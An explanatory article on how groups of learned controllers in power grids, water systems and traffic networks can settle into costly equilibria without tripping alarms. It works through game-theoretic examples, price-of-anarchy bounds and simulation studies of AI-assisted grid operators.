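# Learned controllers in critical infrastructure: how they can fail without a fault, and how to check them

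## What a learned controller does, and what it means to fail without a fault

A controller is a device or program that keeps a physical process close to a wanted state. Power grids, waterworks, heating networks and road junctions use many of them, and most follow rules that an engineer wrote. Utilities and their suppliers have also begun to use learned controllers, in which a training procedure fits the rule for choosing actions, using data or a simulator. Several learned controllers can act on the same network, each changing the conditions the others face. Such a group can fail without a fault by settling into a steady pattern that breaks no limit and sets off no alarm, yet costs more, wears equipment faster or leaves less in reserve than another pattern the same machines could follow. There is little direct evidence of this from working infrastructure, and most of what is known comes from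 theory, simulation and neighbouring fields such as electricity markets.

### Measure, decide, act, repeat

Every controller runs the same loop. At a substation, a voltage regulator reads the voltage on the outgoing line and compares it with a target band. If the voltage is outside the band, the regulator moves a switch on the transformer (the tap changer) up or down one step, then reads the voltage again. A pump controller does the same with the level in a tank, a building controller adjusts a valve in response to room temperatures, and a traffic signal adjusts the length of the green light in response to the queue at a junction. Human operators run a slower version of the loop above these controllers. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists a grid operator's work as collecting data, evaluating the state of the grid and transferring power, along with forecasting, scheduling and dispatch.

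In a conventional controller, the "decide" step is a rule an engineer can read, such as "if the voltage has stayed under 97% of its nominal value for thirty seconds, raise the tap one step." In a learned controller, this step is a mathematical function, often a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, that takes in the measurements and returns an action. The numbers come from training, and an engineer can tell very little from reading them.

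Reinforcement learning is a common way to fit a learned controller. The designer writes a reward, a formula that gives each moment's result a single score. For a voltage regulator, it might subtract a little for energy lost in the wires, a little for each movement of the tap changer and a great deal for any voltage outside the permitted band. Training usually happens in a simulator. The controller begins with more or less random actions, the simulator works out how the network would respond, and the formula scores the result. An algorithm then adjusts the controller's numbers so that actions followed by higher scores become more likely. This repeats for thousands or millions of rounds. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Huh and Mohapatra (2023), calls the resulting map from perceived state to action a policy. Training tries to raise the return, which adds up the rewards over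 time and usually counts later ones for less.

Training does not protect anything the reward omits. If the designer forgets to penalize tap movements, the controller may wear out the switch to reduce energy loss slightly. Because later rewards are discounted, damage that appears only after ten years has little effect on training unless the designer penalizes it at each step. The reward usually leaves out a neighbour's costs entirely.

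In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) report that researchers have studied this kind of learning for generation control, battery dispatch and network switching. They warn that a bad policy could violate grid limits. Training in a realistic simulator helps, but it depends on good grid models, which they describe as a challenge in their own right.

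### Several controllers, one network

In an invented example, two pumping stations move water up a hillside. The lower station pumps it into a small tank halfway up, and the upper station pumps it from there to a reservoir at the top. Electricity is cheap at night, but both stations' controllers have learned to pump by day. If only the lower station switched to pumping at night, the small tank would overflow before morning and run dry by noon. If only the upper station switched, it would draw on an empty tank, so both stations keep pumping by day.

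This is an equilibrium, a joint pattern of behaviour that no controller can improve for itself by changing alone. Huh and Mohapatra call it a Nash equilibrium and define it the same way, and they caution that a system can have more than one, with starkly different behaviours. The hillside has two, because if both stations pumped at night, the same water would arrive and neither would gain by switching back to daytime on its own.

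Suppose the two stations cost a total of $1,000 a day to run if they pump by day and $700 if they pump by night. The night schedule is the joint optimum, the best total result the controllers could reach if somebody chose their actions together. The efficiency gap is the total cost of what the controllers do minus the total cost at the joint optimum, which is $300 a day when both stations pump by day. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium, here daytime pumping, divided by the total cost at the joint optimum, or about 1.4. It would stay at 1.4 even if both stations were already pumping at night, because it measures how badly the network could settle rather than what the pumps are doing now.

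In practice, training can stall before controllers reach an exact equilibrium, or keep cycling, but customers pay the same bill whether or not the controllers reach one.

### Three kinds of trouble

A component can break, as when a transformer's insulation fails, a level sensor freezes at one reading, or a control program crashes. A network can also cross a limit while every component works. Stewart and colleagues give two examples of limits for the US grid, a frequency of 60 hertz and a voltage within 5% of its nominal value. The hillside pumps are a third case. Every part works and every tank stays in range, but the utility overpays by $300 a day for as long as the pattern lasts.

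Protection relays and alarms deal well with broken parts and crossed limits, because both show up in measurements. A relay compares a current, voltage or frequency with a fixed setting and opens a circuit breaker when the reading stays past it for long enough. An alarm makes a similar comparison and alerts a person. An efficiency gap is the difference between what the network did and what it could have done. Relays and alarms can't detect it because no sensor measures what could have happened, so somebody has to calculate it.

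Smarter detection doesn't solve this by itself. Stewart and colleagues describe methods that learn the "normal" patterns in grid data and flag the outliers. If the pumps have run by day ever since the utility installed them, such a method would learn daytime pumping as normal and flag a switch to the cheaper schedule. Choi shows a dashboard that applies an AI model to alarms from the control system, but such a tool starts from alarms that some threshold has already raised. An experienced operator might notice that the schedule looks odd. Stewart and colleagues list the loss of such manual checks among the operational risks of AI, since reliance on automation can reduce them and let latent failures go unnoticed "until critical".

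The costs take several forms:

- **Energy.** The heat a wire gives off grows with the square of the current, so a pattern that crowds power onto one line wastes more than its share there.
- **Wear.** Tap changers, pumps and batteries age with every needless operation, and two controllers working against each other produce plenty of those.
- **Prices.** When a line fills up, operators have to run dearer generators on the far side of it. CSIS's *AI for the Grid*, from a Washington think tank, puts the cost of such congestion in the United States at over $20 billion a year. CSIS attributes none of that to learned controllers. The figure shows only how much money depends on how full the lines are.
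- **Unequal service.** A total can look respectable while the houses at the end of a street get the worst voltage, or one approach to a junction gets all the long red lights.
- **Lost margin.** Operating margin is the distance between the present state of a system and the limit at which equipment trips or suffers damage. Losing some of it may cost nothing at all until the day the network needs it.

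In the position paper *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) imagine self-driving cars from different makers whose strategies are incompatible. Over time the cars come to drive slowly, leave large gaps and hesitate at intersections. Accidents fall, but commutes take longer and fuel is wasted. This is a thought experiment with no measurements behind it, but it shows how a system can look safer on the one statistic everyone watches and still get worse.

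### One goal or several

Two quite different causes can produce such a pattern, and Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report with several dozen authors from universities and AI laboratories, give them separate names. Miscoordination means that AI systems with the same objective fail to fit their behaviour together. Conflict means that systems with different objectives reach a result that someone could improve for at least one of them without making any other worse off. (They add collusion, in which systems cooperate at the expense of somebody else, typically a customer. That is mainly a problem for markets.)

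The hillside pumps are a case of miscoordination, since one utility owns both and has a single goal for them. Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on miscoordination using GPT-3.5, a language model that was already old at the time. They trained one copy on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The models failed in 2 of 40 simulated scenes without this training and in 31 of 40 with it, although each copy did what it had been trained to do. The experimenters chose clashing conventions on purpose, so the result doesn't show how often such clashes will happen, and a blocked ambulance is hardly a silent failure. The experiment does show that two controllers can fail together even when each acts as it was trained to.

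Li and colleagues show how three programs with different goals can conflict without anyone making a mistake. In their example, an electric car is plugged into a home charger. The car's battery manager restricts charging to make the battery last, while the charger tries to deliver as much power as it can when the price is low or before a planned trip. A building automation system also keeps changing its own settings to suit the occupants, and the utility's forecasting models can no longer track the load.

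Whether controllers have conflicting goals depends more on their rewards than on who owns them, though sorting cases by ownership usually works. A utility that rewards one of its controllers for low energy losses and another for few switching operations creates a conflict between them. Two cars with different owners can have nearly the same goal when both need to avoid a collision.

This distinction determines who can fix the problem. When controllers share a goal, their owner can train them together or impose a convention ("everyone pumps at night"). When goals differ, each controller already does what its owner asked, and more training only makes it better at that, so somebody has to change the prices, the contracts or the rules. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another, whereas conflict may get worse as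 they become more capable. However, Stewart and colleagues point out that smaller utilities often buy tools with the models already built in and lack the bargaining power to have a supplier adjust them. Such a utility may own every controller on its network, all with the same goal, and still be unable to retrain them together.

Hammond and colleagues warn more broadly that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact, and that energy management, transport networks and other critical infrastructure are likely settings. They also say that groups of interacting AI systems are still rare, and that the existing ones often work under tight control, as in automated warehouses. None of their thirteen case studies comes from a power, water or heating network, so for infrastructure the warning is a forecast, though the mechanism is plausible.

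### An invented example: the line with 8 megawatts to spare

In this example, a power line is rated at 100 megawatts (MW), and learned controllers run the batteries, chargers and building systems on both sides of it. The numbers are made up.

| | At the joint optimum | At the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the line | 80 MW | 92 MW |
| Margin below the rating | 20 MW | 8 MW |
| Load after a neighbouring outage adds 15 MW | 95 MW | 107 MW |
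| Result | 5 MW to spare | 7 MW over the rating |

On an ordinary day, neither column gives anyone cause to complain, and an alarm set at the line's rating would not go off in either. The line runs hotter at 92 MW than at 80 MW. At the same voltage it loses about 32% more energy, because it carries 1.15 times the load and losses rise with the square of the load. Other lines carry correspondingly less, so the network's total losses rise by a smaller amount, which could easily go unnoticed in the monthly figures.

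Then a neighbouring line goes out of service and its power shifts onto the remaining lines. At the joint optimum, the line could take the extra 15 MW, but at the equilibrium it is already carrying 92 MW, so the extra power puts it 7% over its rating. This need not be a disaster, since lines can often carry somewhat more than their normal rating for a short time. But an operator now has to cut load or redirect power quickly, and if that fails, a relay may disconnect the line and shift its 107 MW onto the next one. Investigators would find an outage, an overload, and controllers that had all behaved as designed. They might stop there unless they asked why the line was carrying 92 MW before the outage.

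The equilibrium leaves the network unprotected against outages that add between 8 and 20 MW to the line. Smaller outages do no harm in either case, and larger ones overload the line in both. Weather can also overload the line without an outage. CSIS notes that hot, still air reduces what a line can carry. If such weather lowered the limit to 90 MW, the line carrying 92 MW would already be overloaded.

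A strong objection to this example is that a competent control room would never let it happen. Operators of large transmission grids routinely simulate the loss of each major component and rearrange the flows if any single loss would cause an overload. They would see the 107 MW in a simulation long before it occurred on the grid. Choi's slides list "What happens if something goes wrong?" among the operator's concerns. The operator would pay a generator to run differently, which would turn the lost margin into a financial cost and remove most of the danger.

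The objection holds only for networks where somebody runs the simulation, and only for the outages they choose to simulate. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single outages but 499,500 possible pairs. The simulation also has to include how the learned controllers respond to the outage, since a fleet of batteries reacting to it could change the 15 MW figure. So the hazard is greatest where nobody runs these simulations, which is more likely on local distribution networks, private industrial sites, and water or heating systems than on the main transmission grid.

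### How far utilities let AI act

Utilities mostly use AI to advise their operators. Stewart and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that utilities are still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation for safety reasons, though some closed-loop systems exist, such as one at Entergy Louisiana that reroutes power automatically. They recommend human supervision for an AI system that controls a transmission breaker, but say one that writes text messages about outages can run alone. CSIS describes AI tools for the US grid as still at the pilot stage. It also cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70% of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, and 23% for daily operations, a category that includes even load forecasting. *AI In Grid Operations*, by the analyst firm Verdantix, likewise finds that adoption "remains limited in real-time autonomous control".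 Research funding in 2026 still goes largely to tools that assist people. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, describes federal funding for tools that help manage operations, speed up connection studies and support operators in real time.

The energy industry's present caution may be temporary. A survey by S&P Global found that energy companies have invested faster than other industries in AI that needs little or no human intervention, although investment doesn't always lead to deployment, and respondents expected only 43% of their recent AI projects to pay back within a year. The industry hasn't yet agreed even on terms. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that more than 25 organisations, including large grid operators and the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, have joined an effort to define failure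 modes and levels of autonomy for AI in operations.

Caution in the control room also does not cover much of the equipment that matters here. The research institute RAND describes AI that already adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings and shifts electricity use to cheaper hours. Stewart and colleagues mention that the meter maker Itron is adding AI processing to a platform with more than 13 million devices, and that possible uses include voltage optimisation. Such equipment sits at the edge of the network, often belongs to customers, and acts without human approval. If learned controllers do settle into behaviour that works poorly in combination, this seems more likely to happen at the edge than in the transmission control room. The edge is also where outage simulation is scarcest.

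For systems inside the utility, Stewart and colleagues recommend introducing autonomy gradually. The AI first runs in "shadow mode", making suggestions that operators compare with their own decisions. Next, people approve each action. The system acts by itself only after it has built a good record, for which they give 99% correct recommendations as an example. This is a sensible way to find a bad controller, but it judges one system at a time against the people it may replace, so a utility could approve ten controllers this way without ever seeing them act together. The number of controllers may matter a good deal. In thousands of simulated runs of a working grid, RAND researchers found that the system performed well until a critical mass of operators had AI, and then its performance began to decline.

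## Why learners can settle on a poor joint result: the theory

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It shows that conflict and miscoordination can each make capable controllers do badly together, and a few small numbers are enough to derive both results. They hold whether or not either problem occurred in RAND's simulation.

### A cost that falls on others

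The economist Arthur Pigou's classic example is about roads, but it works just as well for charging electric cars. One unit of charging demand, spread over a great many small chargers, can go into either of two hours. In the early hour the cost per unit equals the load, x, so charging costs 0.5 per unit if half the demand is there and 1 if all of it is. In the late hour it always costs 1. (Losses in a wire behave this way, since a total that grows with the square of the load means a loss per unit that grows with the load.)

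Suppose each charger has learned to pick the cheaper hour. As long as any demand remains in the late hour, x is below 1 and the early hour is cheaper, so chargers keep moving until all of them are in the early hour and pay 1. The total cost is 1. No charger can lower its own cost by switching hours, because the late hour also costs 1, so this is an equilibrium.

A planner would minimise the total bill. With x early and 1 − x late, that bill is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = ½, where it comes to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The price of anarchy is therefore 1/0.75, or 4/3. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that better optimisation can't close this gap, because at equilibrium each learner's choice is already the best for itself, given what the others do.

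A charger that moves into the early hour pays x. Its arrival also raises the price slightly for everyone already there, and those increases add up to another x, which its reward leaves out. At the even split, a late charger compares the early price of 0.5 with the late price of 1 and moves, although the move costs the network as much as it saves. A toll equal to x would make the charger pay for the increases it causes. It would then compare 2x with 1, and the load would settle at the even split.

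Leaving the toll aside, nobody pays more at the even split than at the equilibrium, where everyone pays 1. The early half pays 0.5 and the late half still pays 1. Without a toll, the split doesn't last, because every late charger would rather charge early.

The gap also grows with the number of companies. Suppose n companies each control an equal share of the demand and each minimises its own total bill. Each company takes into account the price rise it causes for its own chargers, but not for those of other companies. It moves demand into the early hour until the load there plus its own part of that load equals 1, which puts the total early load at n/(n + 1). A single company chooses one half, and there is no gap. Two companies choose two thirds, and the bill is 0.78. With ten companies the bill is 0.92, which restores about two thirds of the full gap.

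Some gaps of this kind are small. In *Equilibria of Fully Decentralized Learning in Networked Systems*, Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2023) study feedback controllers on a linked system such as a microgrid (a small local grid). Each controller measures only its own site's deviation from a target and learns how hard to push back, a number called the gain. It is penalised for its own deviation and effort. They prove that an equilibrium exists and give a method for the controllers to learn it without communicating. Pushing harder also steadies the neighbouring site, but the controller's penalty doesn't include that benefit, so it pushes too little. For example, if two sites in their model each recover by themselves at a rate of 1.1 and pull on each other at a rate of 1, and deviation and effort count equally, each controller settles on a gain of about 0.61. If both used 0.77 instead, their total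 penalty would fall by only about 2%.

### When more capacity makes things worse

The mathematician Dietrich Braess found that adding a road can slow down every driver. In a simple example, one unit of traffic travels from a start to a finish by a northern or a southern route. The northern route begins with a leg whose travel time equals the amount of traffic on it and ends with a leg that always takes 1 unit of time. The southern route has the same two kinds of leg in the opposite order. Drivers split evenly between the routes, and each trip takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 units of time.

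Now the city opens a link from the middle of the northern route to the middle of the southern one, and crossing it takes no time. A driver can take the first northern leg, cross over and finish on the last southern leg, for a travel time of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Others follow, both legs fill up, and soon everyone's trip takes 1 + 1 = 2. Going back to an old route would also take 2, so nobody does. The lowest possible average is still 1.5, which the drivers would get if they all ignored the link.

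Garrido-Merchán concludes that giving self-interested learned controllers more actions can leave them with a worse equilibrium, so a worse result after an upgrade doesn't necessarily mean that the training went wrong. For example, a software update might let home batteries sell power as well as store it. The update might help, but testing one battery at a time won't show whether it does.

The paradox also occurs in power grids, through a different mechanism. Electricity divides among all available paths according to their electrical properties, not their cost, so a weak line on one path can limit how much power a strong parallel path may carry. Removing a connection can then help. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a survey of methods for switching lines on and off, gives a three-node example in which a cheap and an expensive generator each produce 100 MW, at a total cost of $15,000 an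 hour. Splitting one substation's connections into two separate groups allows the cheap generator to supply all 200 MW, which cuts the cost to $10,000 an hour.

The survey reports a larger calculation on a standard test grid with 118 nodes under congested conditions. Generation costs $2,898.57 an hour with every line in service. Switching off one well-chosen line cuts that cost by 6.32%, switching off five cuts it by 13.00%, and switching off 42, the best result, cuts it by 18.68%. The calculation uses a simplified model of power flow, and the survey warns that opening so many lines could compromise the grid's security.

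One optimiser sets every generator in these calculations, so self-interest plays no part. They still matter to the efficiency gap because they change the benchmark it is measured against. The joint optimum costs $2,898.57 if every line must stay in service, but $2,357.06 if lines may be opened. A grid running at $2,898.57 therefore has no gap by the first benchmark and costs 23% more than the second. Anyone who reports an efficiency gap has to state which actions the central benchmark allowed.

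Physicists have also studied how a new line affects a grid's stability. Witthaut and Timme (2012), in *Braess's paradox in oscillator networks, desynchronization and power outage*, modelled a grid as a set of machines that must turn in step, and found that an added line can push them out of step. *Linear Stability and the Braess Paradox in Coupled Oscillators Networks* (2015) reports that, in a model with the layout of the British transmission grid, a new line can put more load on lines that are already strained, make the grid less stable, or do both. Tchawou Tchuisseu, Gomila and colleagues (2018), in *Curing Braess' Paradox by Secondary Control in Power Grids*, found on a small sample network that a strong enough secondary control, the slower loop that brings frequency back to its nominal value, may remove the paradox. Experimenters have since reproduced the paradox in a physical AC set-up.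 These studies are good evidence that it can occur in grids, but they don't establish how often it occurs in working ones, and none of them involves learned controllers.

### Stuck at 7 when 11 is available

The chargers and drivers all had separate bills. Controllers that share a single reward can also end up in a poor pattern, even though they have no reason to exploit one another. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier gave an example in 1998, now called the climbing game. One controller picks a row of a table while the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

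| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

For the two pumping stations on the hillside, A and a might be a precisely timed night schedule that wastes nothing if both stations follow it but floods the middle tank if only one does. C and c would be a cautious schedule that never does much harm.

Early in training both controllers act almost at random, so each learns how well its actions do with a random partner. For the row controller, A averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3, B averages −5.7 and C averages 1.7. For the column controller, a averages −6.3, b averages −7.7 and c averages 3.7. The cautious actions, C and c, have the highest averages, so the controllers settle on the bottom-right cell, where each earns 5.

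From there, the row controller does better against c by switching to B, which yields 6. The column controller then does better against B by switching to b, which yields 7. Against b, the row controller's choices yield −30, 7 and 0, so it stays with B. The column controller has no better reply to B either, so the pair stays at 7. To reach 11, both would have to switch in the same round, because a switch by either one alone yields −30.

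Both controllers' estimates are correct. A is a terrible action against the partners that each one met, and more training against the same partner would confirm it. If the partner mixes only a and b, A becomes the row controller's best reply only when the partner plays a more than 73% of the time. Ordinary exploration, in which a trained controller occasionally tries a random action, never comes close to that rate.

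If one program picked both actions, it could try all nine cells and keep the best. But each device must later act on its own measurements, so owners who train controllers together often want a method between this and separate training. A common one learns a separate score for each controller's actions and assumes that the scores add up to the joint result. For the climbing game, the best additive fit to all nine cells, weighted equally, gives the top score to C and c. It predicts 8.8 for that cell, where the actual result is 5, and −9.2 for the cell where the actual result is 11. The two controllers would therefore get 5, less than the 7 they could have found separately. Garrido-Merchán illustrates the general problem with a smaller table, for which the best additive fit is wrong by 8 in every cell, and notes that no amount of data corrects the error. Other methods of joint training can represent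 such tables, so a buyer should ask which method the supplier used.

### Why improvement stops, and where

The climb from 5 to 6 to 7 had to end because every step raised the same number and the table has only nine cells. Game theorists call a game like this a potential game, meaning that one function of everybody's actions, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a controller's own payoff whenever that controller alone changes its action. The controllers don't need access to this function. If each changes its action only when it gains, the potential rises at every step. There are finitely many joint actions, so the potential can't rise forever, and the changes stop at an equilibrium, where no controller can gain by changing its action alone.

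Any game with one shared reward is a potential game, with the reward itself as the potential. So is a game in which each controller's reward is a shared term plus a term that depends only on its own action, such as network losses plus wear on its own switch. Games in which users compete for resources are also potential games if the reward from using each resource depends only on how many use it, and each user decides separately and maximises only its own reward. Potential games have a sequential version for problems that unfold over time, and controllers that each follow the gradient of their own reward still converge to an equilibrium in it. Garrido-Merchán describes this as the strongest guarantee available to learners that don't coordinate.

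This guarantees that the learners will settle, but they can settle on a poor joint result. Suppose ten equal chargers replace Pigou's continuous demand, and the early hour costs each charger in it a tenth of the number charging then. The potential is now a cost, so improving moves lower it. It equals 0.1 for the first early charger, plus 0.2 for the second and so on, plus 1 for each late charger.

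| Chargers in the early hour | Potential | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| 7 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 10.0 |

From the best split, the sixth charger lowers its own cost by 0.4 by moving to the early hour, so the potential falls by 0.4. The move adds 0.1 to the cost of each of the five chargers already there, so the total cost rises by 0.1. Each further move also lowers the cost for the charger that moves but raises the total. The moves stop at nine early chargers because the tenth would have a cost of 1 in either hour.

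In the climbing game the potential does equal the group's reward, but the climb ends at the nearest peak, which may not be the highest. Nothing limits how low that peak can be. If the rewards of 7, 6 and 5 were 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 instead, the same steps would lead the pair to 0.7, even though 11 would still be available.

The price of stability, which compares the joint optimum with the best equilibrium instead of the worst, helps to tell the two failures apart. In the climbing game it is 1, because the outcome that pays 11 is an equilibrium, and a convention or a coordinated restart could recover the whole loss. In Pigou's original version with continuous demand, it is 4/3, the same as the price of anarchy. Every equilibrium is equally bad in that version, so a convention helps only if somebody also enforces it or changes the prices.

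Random exploration may not free controllers from a poor equilibrium. In log-linear learning, also called SoftMax learning, one controller at a time reconsiders its action and picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × payoff). β sets how strongly the controller favours better options, so a low β means a lot of experimenting. For potential games, the long-run behaviour is known exactly. As β grows, the group spends nearly all its time in the joint actions with the highest potential.

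Whether that is good depends on the game. Garrido-Merchán works through the stag hunt, which fits two controllers that each choose an ambitious or a cautious schedule. If both are ambitious, each gets 4, and if both are cautious, each gets 3. If only one is ambitious, it gets 1 and its cautious partner still gets 3. At β = 0.5, both are ambitious 26% of the time and both are cautious 43% of the time. At β = 2 those shares are 12% and 85%, and at β = 10 both are cautious 99.995% of the time. A controller does better by being ambitious only if its partner is ambitious more than two thirds of the time, so occasional mistakes favour the safer but worse equilibrium.

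With a fully shared reward, the potential is the reward itself, so the same kind of learning does eventually favour the joint optimum, but reaching it can take a long time. In the climbing game at β = 2, a pair that has settled on a reward of 7 needs nearly three million revisions on average to reach the optimum of 11, or about three hundred years at one revision an hour.

### An upper limit on the loss

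Some games do have a limit on how bad an equilibrium can be. The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden showed in 2015 that many of the known limits follow from one inequality. Write C(a) for the total cost when the controllers take the joint action a. Let a* be any other joint action, such as the planner's choice. A game is smooth, with numbers λ > 0 and μ < 1, if for every such pair

Σᵢ costᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(a*) + μ·C(a).

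The inequality caps the sum on its left side. Each term in that sum is the cost controller i would incur if it switched to its part of the planner's choice while all the others stayed where they are.

Suppose that a is an equilibrium. Each controller's cost is then at most what it would be if that controller alone switched. Summing over all controllers gives C(a) ≤ λ·C(a*) + μ·C(a), and rearranging gives C(a) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(a*). The price of anarchy is therefore at most λ/(1 − μ).

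For the chargers, let x be the present early load and y the load the planner would choose. If each charger switched alone to the planner's choice, those in the early hour would pay the present price x, so the bills would add up to yx + (1 − y). Since (y − x/2)² is never negative, yx is at most y² + x²/4. The total is therefore at most the planner's bill plus a quarter of the present bill, so λ is 1, μ is ¼ and the limit is 4/3. The same limit holds for a network of any size or shape if demand comes from very many small users and each cost is a constant plus a multiple of the load.

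The only property of equilibrium this argument uses is that no controller would have done better by sticking to its part of the planner's choice. A learner's regret over a period is the cost it incurred minus the cost of the best single action it could have used throughout, judged afterwards. If the average regret per round is close to zero, each controller's average cost is at most slightly above what its part of the planner's choice would have cost. Summing over controllers and rounds, and applying the inequality in each round, gives the same limit on the average cost, plus a small term for the remaining regret. The limit therefore holds even if the controllers never reach an equilibrium or settle at all.

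Several simple learning rules are proven to have low regret. One of them, multiplicative weights, shifts probability towards actions according to how well they have done so far. Its average regret shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds reduce it to a tenth. Most neural controllers have no such proof. Regret can also be estimated from operating data, and some of the tests described later use such estimates.

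### Learning that never settles

The guarantees for potential games don't carry over to games in general. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no learning rule reaches equilibrium in every game if it is fixed, keeps no memory and uses a controller's own payoffs without knowing the others'. Garrido-Merchán explains that this result is narrower than people often make it sound. A rule that adds randomness and remembers two rounds can reach an equilibrium in any game that has one in which nobody randomises.

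Cycling can be hard to spot. Garrido-Merchán ran two multiplicative-weights learners against each other at rock-paper-scissors, starting close to the equilibrium, where each player chooses each option with probability one third. After 2,000 steps, a standard measure of their distance from equilibrium had grown from 0.036 to 1.202, and the first player's probability of choosing rock had drifted from 0.40 to 0.14. The average score stayed at zero, so an engineer who watched only the reward curve would think training had finished.

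More controllers make settling less likely, at least when each one affects all the others. *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which Q-learning, a common method, failed to settle with as few as five agents when the agents explored little. The paper itself found that Q-learning settled even with 200 agents if each one interacted with only a few neighbours. This is encouraging for infrastructure, where many effects are local, though a shared price or the grid's frequency links all the controllers.

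The guarantee, however, requires each agent's exploration rate (roughly 1/β in the SoftMax rule) to exceed the product of two numbers, one for how densely the network connects the agents and one for how far neighbours' interests coincide. For two controllers playing the climbing game, that product is about 79. At that exploration rate, they would settle on the same pattern whatever their starting point, but they would choose almost at random and earn an average of about −3. An operator would much prefer the payoff of 7. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so controllers that explore less may also settle, though without the guarantee.

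Czechowski and Oliehoek (2023), in *Safe Multi-agent Learning via Trapping Regions*, point to a known case in which learners that cycle without ever settling get a better total result than the stationary equilibrium would give them. They propose proving that learning stays inside a chosen region, rather than that it converges. If every learning update on the region's edge points inward, and the steps are small enough, learning that starts inside never leaves. They tried this on four simulated traffic junctions and checked, by sampling points on the edge, that every direction would keep a minimum green time. Checks like this can rule out a driver waiting forever at a red light, but they don't limit the average wait, so the junctions could stay inside the region and still serve traffic badly.

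### What the bounds leave out

Ordinary days may be far from the worst case. In Pigou's example, the ratio reaches 4/3 only when demand is exactly 1. At a demand of 0.5 the gap disappears, because the planner would also put everyone in the early hour. At a demand of 2 the ratio is 2/1.75, or about 1.14.

The limit also depends on the cost curve, so applying it requires knowing that curve. If the cost of the early hour is x⁴ instead of x, it stays low for longer and then climbs steeply. The equilibrium cost is still 1, but the optimum falls to 0.465, which makes the ratio 2.15. Equipment that copes well until it nears its rating behaves more like the x⁴ curve, and engineers often know the steep part least well because they try to avoid operating there.

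Roughgarden's theorem is also limited to decisions that start afresh in each round. A battery that discharges at five o'clock has less energy left at six, and the level of a tank or the temperature of a building also depends on earlier decisions. The theorem therefore excludes a large share of the controllers that utilities would want to check. Garrido-Merchán lists extending it to such sequential problems as an open question and says it is unsettled whether this is even possible.

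The inequality handles physical limits poorly. Its left side includes the cost of each controller switching alone, and in the hillside example a controller that switches alone floods a tank. If a flood costs far more than a day's pumping, λ or μ must be so large that the resulting limit on the ratio is too loose to be useful, even though the true ratio there is only about 1.4.

Calculations of the ratio usually leave out outages. The standard one assumes an intact network and counts the costs of running it, so lost margin has no effect on the ratio unless somebody puts a price on it. Planners can add outages to the model, but this makes the calculation much harder. *Power Grid Topology Control* describes the problem of choosing the best network layout as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. A test grid of only 14 nodes has about 390 billion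 possible layouts if substations can split their connections, and about 330,000 of those would survive the loss of any single component.

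## Simulated grids, water systems and maintenance teams

The theory allows for gaps of almost any size, so a utility can't use it to predict how large its own gap will be. Simulation can measure the gap if someone also computes the joint optimum for the same model. Of the five studies in this section, only a 2026 study of maintenance planning did that. The other four compared learners with simple rules, with one another, or with the best result from their own runs.

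### RAND's grid

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulated grid that did well until too many of its operators had AI. Of the studies here, it most closely addresses what happens as the number of capable controllers on one network grows.

Tapia and colleagues model the grid as a set of equations with two kinds of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which supply groups of consumers, decide how much to take. A generator's payoff falls with its production cost, and an aggregator's rises with the power it delivers. Every operator also pays a large penalty for any imbalance between total supply and total demand. These payoffs make the model a potential game, whose potential equals total benefits minus total production costs minus the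 penalty. Tapia and colleagues use this potential as the grid's score, where near zero is good and very negative is bad.

At each step the program picks one operator at random to reconsider its action, unless a simulated communication failure has cut that operator off. The operator follows the SoftMax rule, so it usually picks an action with a high payoff but sometimes picks a poor one. An "AI-enabled" operator can choose any action it has, while the others can choose only actions near their current one, on the assumption that people can't evaluate every option and prefer to avoid large swings. Neither kind is a learned controller in the usual sense, because nobody trains them and they choose using the exact payoffs of the actions open to them.

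Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each level of adoption, from one AI operator of each type to twelve of each. With one of each, the score climbed slowly and finished at about −15,000 on average. With more operators, it climbed faster, but a growing number of runs then left the best level and drifted towards a stable poor state near −4.5 million. In the baseline version of the model, some runs recovered after they had begun to slip, but none recovered after reaching the poor state.

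The proposed explanation is that an AI operator can make a much bigger mistake than a less capable operator. A generator that can choose any output may, by a rare random choice, drop from nearly full power to almost nothing. The next operator to move may be the wrong type to make up the difference, may already be at its limit, or may make a mistake of its own. Less capable operators steady the grid because they can choose only nearby actions, so their mistakes are small and the next operator can easily correct them.

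When Tapia and colleagues limited the AI operators' range of actions too, the runs stopped collapsing and settled at about −970,000. That loss is roughly a fifth of the loss in the poor state, but about 65 times the average loss with one unrestricted AI operator of each type. The researchers suggest that a wider, though still limited, range of actions might do better.

They also tested three other advantages that AI might bring, one at a time: more frequent turns, fewer lost connections and fewer random errors. None caused the drift.

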